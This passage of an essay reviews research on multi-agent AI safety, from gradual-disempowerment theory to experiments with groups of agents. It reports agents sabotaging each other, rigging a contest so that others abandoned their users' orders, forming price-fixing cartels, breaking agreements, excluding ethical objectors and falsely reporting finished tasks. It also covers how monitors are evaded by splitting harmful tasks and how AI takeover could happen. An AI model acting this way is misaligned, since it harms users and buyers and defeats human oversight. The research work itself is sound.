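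Letting the agents talk to each other would solve the problem in some cases. An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries that use AI systems to respond to a cyber crisis. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each country does best by waiting if it expects the other to wait, so a hotline might be enough. Communication would not be enough in the advertising firm, because agent 1 would gain by breaking a promise to wait. The firm would have to change what the agents are rewarded for or prevent them from launching a campaign without approval.

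### Harms that build up slowly

In the examples so far, it is fairly easy to tell which agents caused the harm and when. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several stories in which AI causes human extinction, but no single person or machine is responsible.

The main story is about what Critch calls the Production Web. Companies start using software that helps managers make decisions, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they can close deals faster, and eventually they can operate without outside input. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they are doing harm, since the test in competition law is whether consumers benefit. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies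 are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether they are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies keep expanding until they have used up or destroyed things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of being left behind. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company within five months. Critch calls this kind of process *robust*, because it continues if someone disrupts one participant, and *agent-agnostic*, because it doesn't matter much who plays which part. A group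 of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and anyone can lead the way.

Competition keeps the Production Web going. A company that slows down to keep people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, so replacing the software in one company would change little. Critch suggests that developers could give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside, or that governments and companies could reduce the pressure to compete and find more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and may both be necessary. It might even be easier to change the whole system than one part of it, just as it can be easier to persuade a group of friends to eat somewhere else than to persuade one of them to leave the group.

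Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument beyond the economy to the other main systems societies depend on. They argue that people could lose their influence over these systems through a series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and it needs soldiers willing to follow its orders. If automated companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the fighting, the government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Each step towards this might look sensible to the people who took it. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would take more research, international coordination and extensive regulation.

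These descriptions of what could go wrong don't establish how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be too simple, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt all of them. People might then regain control, or a gradual decline might turn into a sudden crisis.

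### Would aligned agents prevent this?

A natural objection to all of these arguments is that an agent that truly served its owner would foresee that the Production Web was going to kill its owner, and would give a warning. It could then help the owners of other agents reach an agreement. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI systems could help people resolve conflicts by searching more possible solutions, mediating, and monitoring whether each side keeps its word. If a disaster happened anyway, the objection goes, some of the agents must have been misaligned or not very capable, and single-system research already deals with both problems.

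The objection becomes stronger if looking after people is cheap. Suppose two owners start with the same wealth, which grows at a rate proportional to the share of income they reinvest. One reinvests 99%, and the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. By the time the first owner is 10,000 times richer than at the start, the second is about 6,900 times richer. The second owner has fallen behind but is in no danger of going out of business.

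Hammond and colleagues nevertheless hold that capable, aligned agents can produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes" together, even if their goals are very similar. One reason is that agents may foresee a bad outcome and still fail to prevent it. The two advertising agents could both work out that they would do better by waiting, and they would still act. Fifty companies might all receive a correct warning about the Production Web from their agents, but any company that slowed down alone would lose its customers. They would need an agreement that each could trust the others to keep. Agents may also fail to reach a deal because each has a reason to hide how much it would accept. Hammond and colleagues point out that this problem comes from the agents' incentives, so making them more intelligent may not solve it.

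The objection also depends on whom the agents are aligned with. The pricing agents could predict exactly how much the buyers would lose, but they have no reason to prevent it, because their owners gain. If an aligned agent must also care about the buyers, the harm is ruled out by definition, but developers would then have to decide how an agent should weigh its owner's interests against everyone else's. This is one of the problems that multi-agent researchers want to study.

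I find the objection most convincing for slow disasters that would ruin the owners, because the owners would have a reason to negotiate and the time to do it. It is much weaker for harms that fall on outsiders, or for a crash that is over in 15 minutes.

Even for slow disasters, a lot depends on how much keeping people in control slows an owner's growth. The owner who spent 4% more on human needs stayed in business, but the slowdown could be much greater if people need hours to approve decisions that a competitor's agents make in seconds. If human oversight cut an owner's growth rate in half, that owner would be only 100 times richer by the time the competitor was 10,000 times richer. Single-system research could reduce the slowdown by producing agents that need less supervision. Multi-agent research could make it easier to bear by finding agreements under which all the competitors accept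 the same slowdown.

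## What have experiments with groups of AI agents found?

Theory shows that a group of safe agents can be unsafe, but not how often real groups fail. In 2026 researchers began to measure this in groups of two to several hundred agents. The most informative experiments also give the task to a single agent. If that agent fails too, the problem lies in the model, and a simpler test would have found it. If it succeeds where the group fails, the problem comes from dividing the work or connecting the agents. Most of the groups consisted of copies of one model, so they are a poor guide to how agents from many companies would interact.

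### Teams with a shared goal

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The 45 agents received the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine. They could coordinate on a forum and review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. These agents, running the model Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (word fragments that a language model processes). Agents that worked independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

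The team found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but it could look anywhere, and roughly half of its finds were outside the directories assigned to those agents. Inside those directories, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. They also found different flaws, with only 12 in common. Some team members built tools or specialised in one kind of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to be useful in future. So far the experiment shows no clear gain in efficiency from working together. Anderson adds that coordination may help more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond.

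Programmers who build a game together depend on each other's work, unlike the agents in this search. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. The games were all bad, and it made little difference whether the instructions assigned roles or put one agent in charge. But the five models worked together in different ways. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few of these made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got their changes accepted.

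Opus 4.8's agents had mostly learned to avoid interfering with each other, though anyone who counted only accepted changes would have thought they had learned to collaborate. A test of one agent would not have revealed either pattern. But Anthropic reports no game built by a single agent, so the experiment does not show whether the teams did better or worse than one agent would have.

### Scattered facts

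Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know three points in Ann's favour and one in Ben's. Each also knows one more point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Every agent therefore sees Ann ahead by three points to two, although together they know five points for Ben and three for Ann. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Human groups often get such problems wrong because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

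Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind, with 400 runs for each model, and counted how often the majority voted for the right option. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. Those running the other models were right 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

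If researchers had tested only one agent, these models would therefore have seemed to have mastered the task. This is some of the clearest evidence that researchers need to test groups, but the problems are designed to mislead, and many everyday decisions do not depend on facts scattered in this way.

Mythos 5's high score suggests that better models may overcome the problem, but there is less evidence of this outside the Claude family. *Consilience* (2026) summarises HiddenBench, an earlier test of 15 models from four families in which neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted success. HiddenBench dates from 2025, so perhaps only the strongest recent models have the necessary skill.

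*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) suggests that having models reason before they answer might not be enough to correct a group's mistakes. In experiments with nine models, discussion could correct a group's wrong initial majority only if few enough agents kept their disagreement to themselves. Models that reason before they answer kept quiet less often, but when they went along with the majority, they tended to change their private answer too, so the group lost the dissenting view altogether.

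Agents can also be too trusting. In another experiment, Anthropic had one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could discover this only by noticing contradictions between the reports. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The scouts were scripts, so the experiment tested only a single agent, but it still gives some evidence of how that agent might behave in a group. Making agents more sceptical would help here, but it could make the hidden-profile groups perform worse, because an agent with a decisive fact needs the others to believe it.

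### One agent for each user

People increasingly have their own agents, which may have to share something with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios with up to five models from three companies. In some scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In others, four programmers needed their fixes in a software release before a deadline, or patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The remaining scenarios involved a group order or booking.

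Paliskara and colleagues compared a team with a coordinator in each scenario. In a team, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. A coordinator was a single agent that served everyone. The table shows the average results for two Claude models. The clinic's score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anyone else permanently losing theirs. The other scores are percentages of the best possible result.

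| What the users shared | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

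The teams failed for different reasons. When they shared a computing budget, many agents did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at some point, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

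The programmers' agents often merged their fixes in the wrong order. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents the release manager's priorities and added a lead that dropped the least important fix, and the teams then reached 97%. The researchers ran this version only five times per scenario, and the coordinator never received the priorities, so the result does not show that a team is better than a coordinator.

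At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later date or self-care advice, because a same-day visit meant moving someone's routine appointment. The most effective remedy was to instruct every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and make the booking before the call ended. With these instructions, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. For four of the five models, teams that could not exchange messages but still had shared patient notes did at least as well as teams that could exchange messages.

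The problem with the group orders was timing. In at least 94% of the completed team runs, someone sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent in time in only 47–67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. This fixed 73% of the cases for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. Rerunning the same cases without the rule fixed 46% and 30%, so the rule itself added about 30 percentage points. Letting only a team lead check out was hardly better than a plain rerun.

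Tests of single agents would have missed the idle agents and the late messages, because the coordinators show that the models could do the work. The late messages were a fault in the platform more than in any model, and a simple software rule fixed many of the cases. Such tests might have caught part of the clinic problem, since the remedy was to tell each agent how to treat its own patient.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that for agents serving users, "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design". This is a sensible default for a company that can choose between one agent and several. But strangers and business rivals may not accept a common coordinator, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents meet in a shared workspace, nobody may be able to appoint a team lead.

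Their results also suggest that in a mixed team, users whose agents don't interfere with other users' computing jobs might lose computing time to those whose agents do, though each team in the study ran a single model. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and nobody compared its judgements with those of people. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores.

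### Conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents receive incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own.

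Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, with four hours for each run. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. Newer models were clearly better at making peace, but not always less aggressive. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then reversed this and negotiated.

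A truce between agents may also leave out the people they work for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions. In other runs, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to intervene, which is probably closer to what the users would have wanted. Both kinds of ending count as truces in the 98% figure.

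Researchers could learn part of this by testing one agent against a script that keeps undoing its work. That test would show how quickly the agent turns hostile, but not whether three agents can resolve the conflict together. A more serious limitation is that the agents were identical copies, so each dealt with others that reasoned much as it did. An agent from another company might read an offer of peace as a trick, or exploit it.

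### Ethics in an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents with different roles. Each task rewarded bad behaviour. Ten were business-planning tasks based on cases in which US agencies had acted against companies. In one, the agents had to plan how a regional bank could grow and raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which the false stories attracted more views, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment was expensive.

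With Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the business plans from 1 to 7 against principles from Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because they refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. They also asked people to rate 74 plans without telling them which came from an organisation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations.

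Records of the agents' work suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed to a plan without considering whether it was ethical. When other agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of the conversation. The remaining agents finished the plan. Testing a single agent could not have revealed this, because it would have had no colleagues to exclude it.

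Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 for the business plans and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 for the news task, where single agents and organisations improved by the same amount. Better training of the model removed most of the gap in two of the three settings, which is good evidence for single-system research. However, researchers had to test organisations to find out that the gap had not narrowed in the third.

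The gap also varied by model. It was large for Sonnet 4, but the two GPT models showed no consistent difference. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation, and GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Each organisation ran a single model, and all five models are now well behind the leading ones.

### Prices and broken promises

Price-fixing needs at least two sellers, so a test of one agent can show at most whether it is willing to take part. Anthropic placed three to eight Claude agents in a market where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

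The second result is weaker evidence of collusion than the first, because sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the price is above the competitive level, which Anthropic does not report.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their sellers mostly ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and could not talk to each other. The researchers made some agents patient, by telling them to maximise long-run profit, and others short-sighted.

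| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

In the simple theory of repeated pricing, thousands of sellers can sustain a high price if they react quickly, but in these experiments five sellers failed to reach one. Differences between sellers mostly made collusion harder, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the price set by the larger one. Experiments with identical agents may therefore exaggerate the danger of collusion in some real markets, though sellers who all use the same popular pricing service might well resemble those agents.

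Results from markets with models from different companies are less reassuring. The testing company Andon Labs simulates agents managing competing vending machines. Vending Times (2026) reports on a version with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. The agents began to coordinate prices even though they came from three developers. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In total, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Buyers gain when sellers break a price-fixing agreement, but an agent that breaks agreements this often could be a problem in any honest partnership.

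Newer models did not always behave better in these markets. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if the models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents much more often, so it had more opportunities to collude.

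How a model was trained may explain its behaviour better than how new it is. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the lying and illegal cartels in the vending simulation to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson also notes that, apart from some basic tests of group abilities for Opus 5, this simulation was the only multi-agent test in the reports that companies publish with new models.

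### Copies and mixtures

Copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact. Anthropic found that when 30 agents started to build a game at the same time, 18 created a separate version of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When a group had to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

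An agent's habits matter more when it shares something scarce with other agents. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing this might have caused no trouble.

Researchers could show that copies of an agent make similar choices without studying a group, by giving one agent the same task in 30 separate runs and counting how often it picks the same name. It is harder to know how well such small tests predict what large groups will do. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) studied this with a quiz in which each copy of a model had only some of the answers. A rule forbade sharing answers, but the copies could leave notes on a common website. The average rate of forbidden sharing across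 five models rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128.

The behaviour of pairs predicted the results for groups of up to 16 copies to within about two percentage points. In larger groups, most models shared answers more than their behaviour in pairs had predicted, because copies also responded to what many others had written. The typical error at 64 and 128 copies was seven points, so the small tests were still a useful guide. These results support relying mainly on small tests, but tests of large groups are still necessary.

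More capable models did not necessarily share more. Tan and colleagues tested 14 models in groups of 16, and the rule reduced sharing in eight of the models but did not reliably prevent it. Groups that mixed two models shared less than the average of the two models' separate groups, because agents tended to coordinate with copies of the same model. Like the pricing experiments, this suggests that a population of different models is less prone to collusion, at least when the agents cannot easily talk.

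But different models won't necessarily cooperate when people want them to. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared models in the same game, with the same incentives and network of contacts, and found very different levels of cooperation. The two models examined more closely also produced less varied outcomes than people did. A group of copies of one model is therefore a poor substitute for a group of different models or a human population.

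A model's scores on standard tests also don't show how it will affect a group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three games where selfish choices benefit the individual but harm the group. The games simulated agents copying whichever strategies had earned the most. In large groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. A model that scored high on standard tests could still produce strategies that made cooperation collapse.

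### Agents outside controlled experiments

Laboratory games leave out much of what agents encounter in real use, such as memory that lasts for weeks and strangers who want to trick them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which 20 researchers tried to break six agents. Four agents ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and broad control of their own virtual machines.

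The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven cases. In one, someone who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After the person twice approved resetting its whole email setup, the agent did so and lost access to its mail. In other cases, agents passed unsafe practices on to each other or reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

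Many of these failures depended more on having several people than on having several agents. The email case involved one agent, its owner and a stranger, and people started most of what the agents did during the trial. Researchers could reproduce such a case with a single agent by adding a second person with conflicting wishes. Shapira and colleagues also let strangers contact the agents directly, which the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, warns against. They wanted to show that these weaknesses exist, so their cases don't indicate how common the failures are.

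Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has a much larger population. Its agents also run on OpenClaw, which lets owners choose the model and write the instructions. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed the site's first eight months, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Many of the patterns resembled those on human sites. A few posts attracted most of the discussion, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post.

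Moltbook differed from Reddit, the human site it imitates, in how upvotes grew with comments. Upvotes on Reddit grow roughly in proportion to comments, but a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments received only about six times as many upvotes. Conversations also stayed shallow, because agents mostly replied to the original post instead of to each other. Moltbook's similarities to human sites may be due as much to the site's design as to the agents, since a page that puts popular posts at the top will concentrate attention whoever is reading it.

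It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents. A security firm found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate independent agents from those that people were steering. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so irregular posting may mean that a person told it to post. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people, with the rest in between. Li also traced six episodes that had spread widely in the media, including an invented religion, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

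Li's measure was the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts, divided by the average gap. A score below 0.5 counted as autonomous and a score above 1 as human influence. A long interruption raises the score, and the site was offline for 44 hours during the period. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.3. The estimate is therefore reliable only if it excludes the shutdown. Irregular timing also does not show that a person wrote the posts, and Li found no link between an agent's timing and signs of human influence in what it posted.

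The doubt about authorship affects what researchers can conclude about social behaviour on the site. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted their communities' norms, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part did not make agents adapt meaningfully to one another. If owners noticed which posts were popular and told their agents to write more of them, the agents would appear to respond to rewards without learning anything from each other. To tell the difference, researchers would need a record of which posts a person had prompted.

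## Which is easier to study, and which gives faster feedback?

How soon researchers get an answer depends more on whether the system already exists than on how many systems there are. Nobody has yet been able to test the central claims of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on a superintelligence. Anthropic needed only four hours per run to see whether three agents with conflicting orders would settle their conflict, and researchers can test a single current model even faster.

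| Kind of work | Time to a result | Cost | How researchers measure success | What must hold for results to carry over to stronger systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of an idealised superintelligence | Years, with no natural end | Salaries and very little computing | Experts check the proofs and look for holes in the arguments | Real systems resemble the idealised agent |
| Experiments on single current models | Minutes to weeks | Very little for one prompt, thousands of agent-hours for long tasks | Share of runs in which the model misbehaves | Stronger models behave similarly, even when they recognise a test or could get away with more |
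| Experiments on groups of current models | Hours to weeks, sometimes over a year | The cost of a long single-agent test, times the number of agents | Share of group runs that end badly | The same as for single models, and real groups resemble the test groups in size, mixture and connections |
| Monitoring of deployed agents | Days for common failures, months or longer for rare ones | Permanent staff and computing, and some of the users' privacy | Rate of harm in real use | Failures stay visible, and people survive them and can correct them |

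Group experiments take longest when researchers want to see how a group changes over time. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a project that has run for more than a year. It began with four agents that each had a computer and shared a goal and a group chat.

Monitoring can work even if it misses most misuse. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that detecting misuse matters more than refusing it, because an attacker has to get past a refusal only once but must escape detection every time. Suppose a monitor catches only 5% of harmful requests and a plot needs 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the plotter has a 0.6% chance of escaping notice.

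But monitoring may reveal a problem only after it has done harm, and it can be turned off. According to Anderson, OpenAI deliberately disabled monitoring systems during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson also cites work by Makins and others showing that monitors that check one agent at a time fail when someone splits a harmful task among several agents.

### Starting from simple systems that work

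Hendrycks and Woodside built *Pragmatic AI Safety* around fast feedback. They argued that machine learning researchers had solved a wide range of problems, from protein folding to poker, by breaking distant goals into small problems they could test right away, agreeing on how to measure progress, and letting many teams try to beat the best score.

Researchers can't directly test whether a superintelligence would lie to its operators, but they can count how often a current model states something that contradicts what it appears to believe, and then compare remedies. Hendrycks and Woodside think that researchers struggle to tell whether they are making progress until they have a good measure, and that progress is then easier until the easy gains run out. They advise working on problems that have just become measurable. Research on groups of agents is now close to that point, since most of the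 tests are new and few teams have tried to improve the scores.

Hendrycks and Woodside also borrow a rule from *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 book about why large systems fail. The rule is that every complex system that works grew out of a simple one that worked. If researchers can't make today's models safe, they probably can't make more complex versions safe. The same book warns that a large system doesn't behave like the small one it grew from. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore don't assume that a safe small model will become a safe large one, and they want developers to scale up carefully. The warning also applies to groups, because watching three agents share a calendar without conflict may tell us little about how three thousand would behave.

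Theory that starts from a superintelligence does badly by these standards. Nobody knows what kind of system it will be, so researchers have few ways to discover that they are on the wrong track. Hendrycks and Woodside also doubt that anyone can prove a deep learning system safe. They point out that security engineers manage without such proofs. Nobody has proved that RSA, an encryption method used across the internet, is unbreakable, but breaking it would take attackers far too much computation. Similarly, raising a system's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would not prove it safe, but it would prevent about 900 of the 1,000 failures expected over a million risky actions.

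A measure can mislead, however, if it rises whenever models become more capable. Image classifiers that are better at recognising ordinary objects also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar ones, so a team could report progress on safety when it had only built a better classifier. Better classification alone would also not be enough. If the trend in Hendrycks and Woodside's data continued, even a classifier that made no mistakes on ordinary images would score only about 88% at spotting unfamiliar ones, where guessing scores 50%. They want safety researchers to look for methods that improve detection more than this trend predicts, and to measure the effect on general abilities each time.

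Research on groups is especially prone to this problem. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that training agents to do well in games where everyone can gain might make them better at planning in general, and might also make them better at colluding. A team that trains agents to share a computing budget should therefore check whether they have also become quicker to fix prices.

*Pragmatic AI Safety* argues for studying existing systems, and most of its argument applies equally to one system or many. Many of the topics it recommends, such as honesty and resistance to attack, concern single models. Hendrycks and Woodside do object to the assumption that humanity will face a lone superintelligence, because several AI systems might restrain each other, but they identify collusion as a serious obstacle to this.

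### The first critical try

The main objection to relying on feedback is that it stops when people need it most, because nobody can try again after building a superintelligence that kills everyone. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay for MIRI did not claim that alignment was impossible for people with 100 years and unlimited retries.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why tests run before AI systems can overpower humanity might not help. Researchers can safely run tests only before that point, but the systems have to be safe after it. The supplement compares this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. He may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job.

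Researchers could try to trick an AI system into thinking it has a chance to take over, but a superintelligence would be harder to fool. They could also study how the system reasons, but they would need a theory of how its reasoning changes as it becomes more intelligent, and they could not test that theory in advance. A theory can pass thousands of tests and still fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicts the motion of almost everything people see, but it goes badly wrong near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

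The same supplement applies the objection to groups. If people relied on several superintelligences to police each other, they could test the arrangement with weaker systems, but it would have to work the first time with strong ones.

Being able to correct mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a mistake can remove that ability. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky describes how NASA lost the Viking 1 Mars lander, which engineers could update from Earth. A software update meant for the batteries accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

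One reply is that researchers can still learn a great deal beforehand. Commenters on *Irretrievability* collected several versions of this argument. Paul Christiano expected people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggested that AI systems might try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers time to practise. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied researchers could learn something, and that the question was whether they would learn enough.

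Studying current models can make a superintelligence safer without making it safe enough. Suppose a superintelligence could have ten flaws, any one of which would be fatal, and eight of them already show up in current models. If researchers fix 90% of those eight, they will have removed most of the flaws, but an average of 2.8 will remain. To do much better, they would have to find the two that current models don't show.

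Barak thinks the share that shows up early will be high, because he expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones. He also doubts that a safety method that shows no sign of working today will succeed later. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is less optimistic and argues that the evidence so far does little to rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme. (The Apollo programme succeeded, after many test flights.)

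Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* instead covers how developers could catch and fix a misaligned model after building it. It compares the safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. This approach is promising for early AGI systems, which may be too weak to defeat several safeguards at once. With a stronger system, the safeguards could fail as Viking's antenna did, except that the system might disable them on purpose.

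People may also be able to avoid a critical try, or at least delay it. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), defines the critical moment as the point when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they chose to. People could try to ensure that no single agent ever has this power by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist one. But they would probably need other AI agents for the defence, and if those agents could join the attacker, together they would have the power that none of them had alone.

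People might then try to prevent the agents from coordinating, and Carlsmith considers AI coordination a neglected research area. But agents could overwhelm humanity without coordinating if many sought power at about the same time. A war might give them all the same opportunity, or one agent's rebellion might encourage the rest. Cutting their communications would not prevent this. People would have a better chance if the attempts were months apart, because they could deal with each one before the next.

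The objection weakens all experiments on current models as evidence about takeover, but it also strengthens the case for studying coordination among many systems, because such coordination may affect when the critical try comes. It does not weaken experiments on harms that people can survive. Price-fixing, blocked clinic calendars and flooded job queues happen before the critical point, so researchers can compare experimental results with real cases and try again.

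The objection doesn't favour theory either, because a theory of superintelligence would also face its real test on the first critical try. Even a proof can contain an unnoticed mistake. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before one of them found the flaw. The supplement concludes that nobody currently has a good enough theory, and that developers should therefore stop pushing AI forward.

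### How well tests predict deployment

Developers face a smaller version of this problem with every release, because users will do things with a new model that its testers didn't try. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well OpenAI could predict the results. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers counted the same behaviours in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

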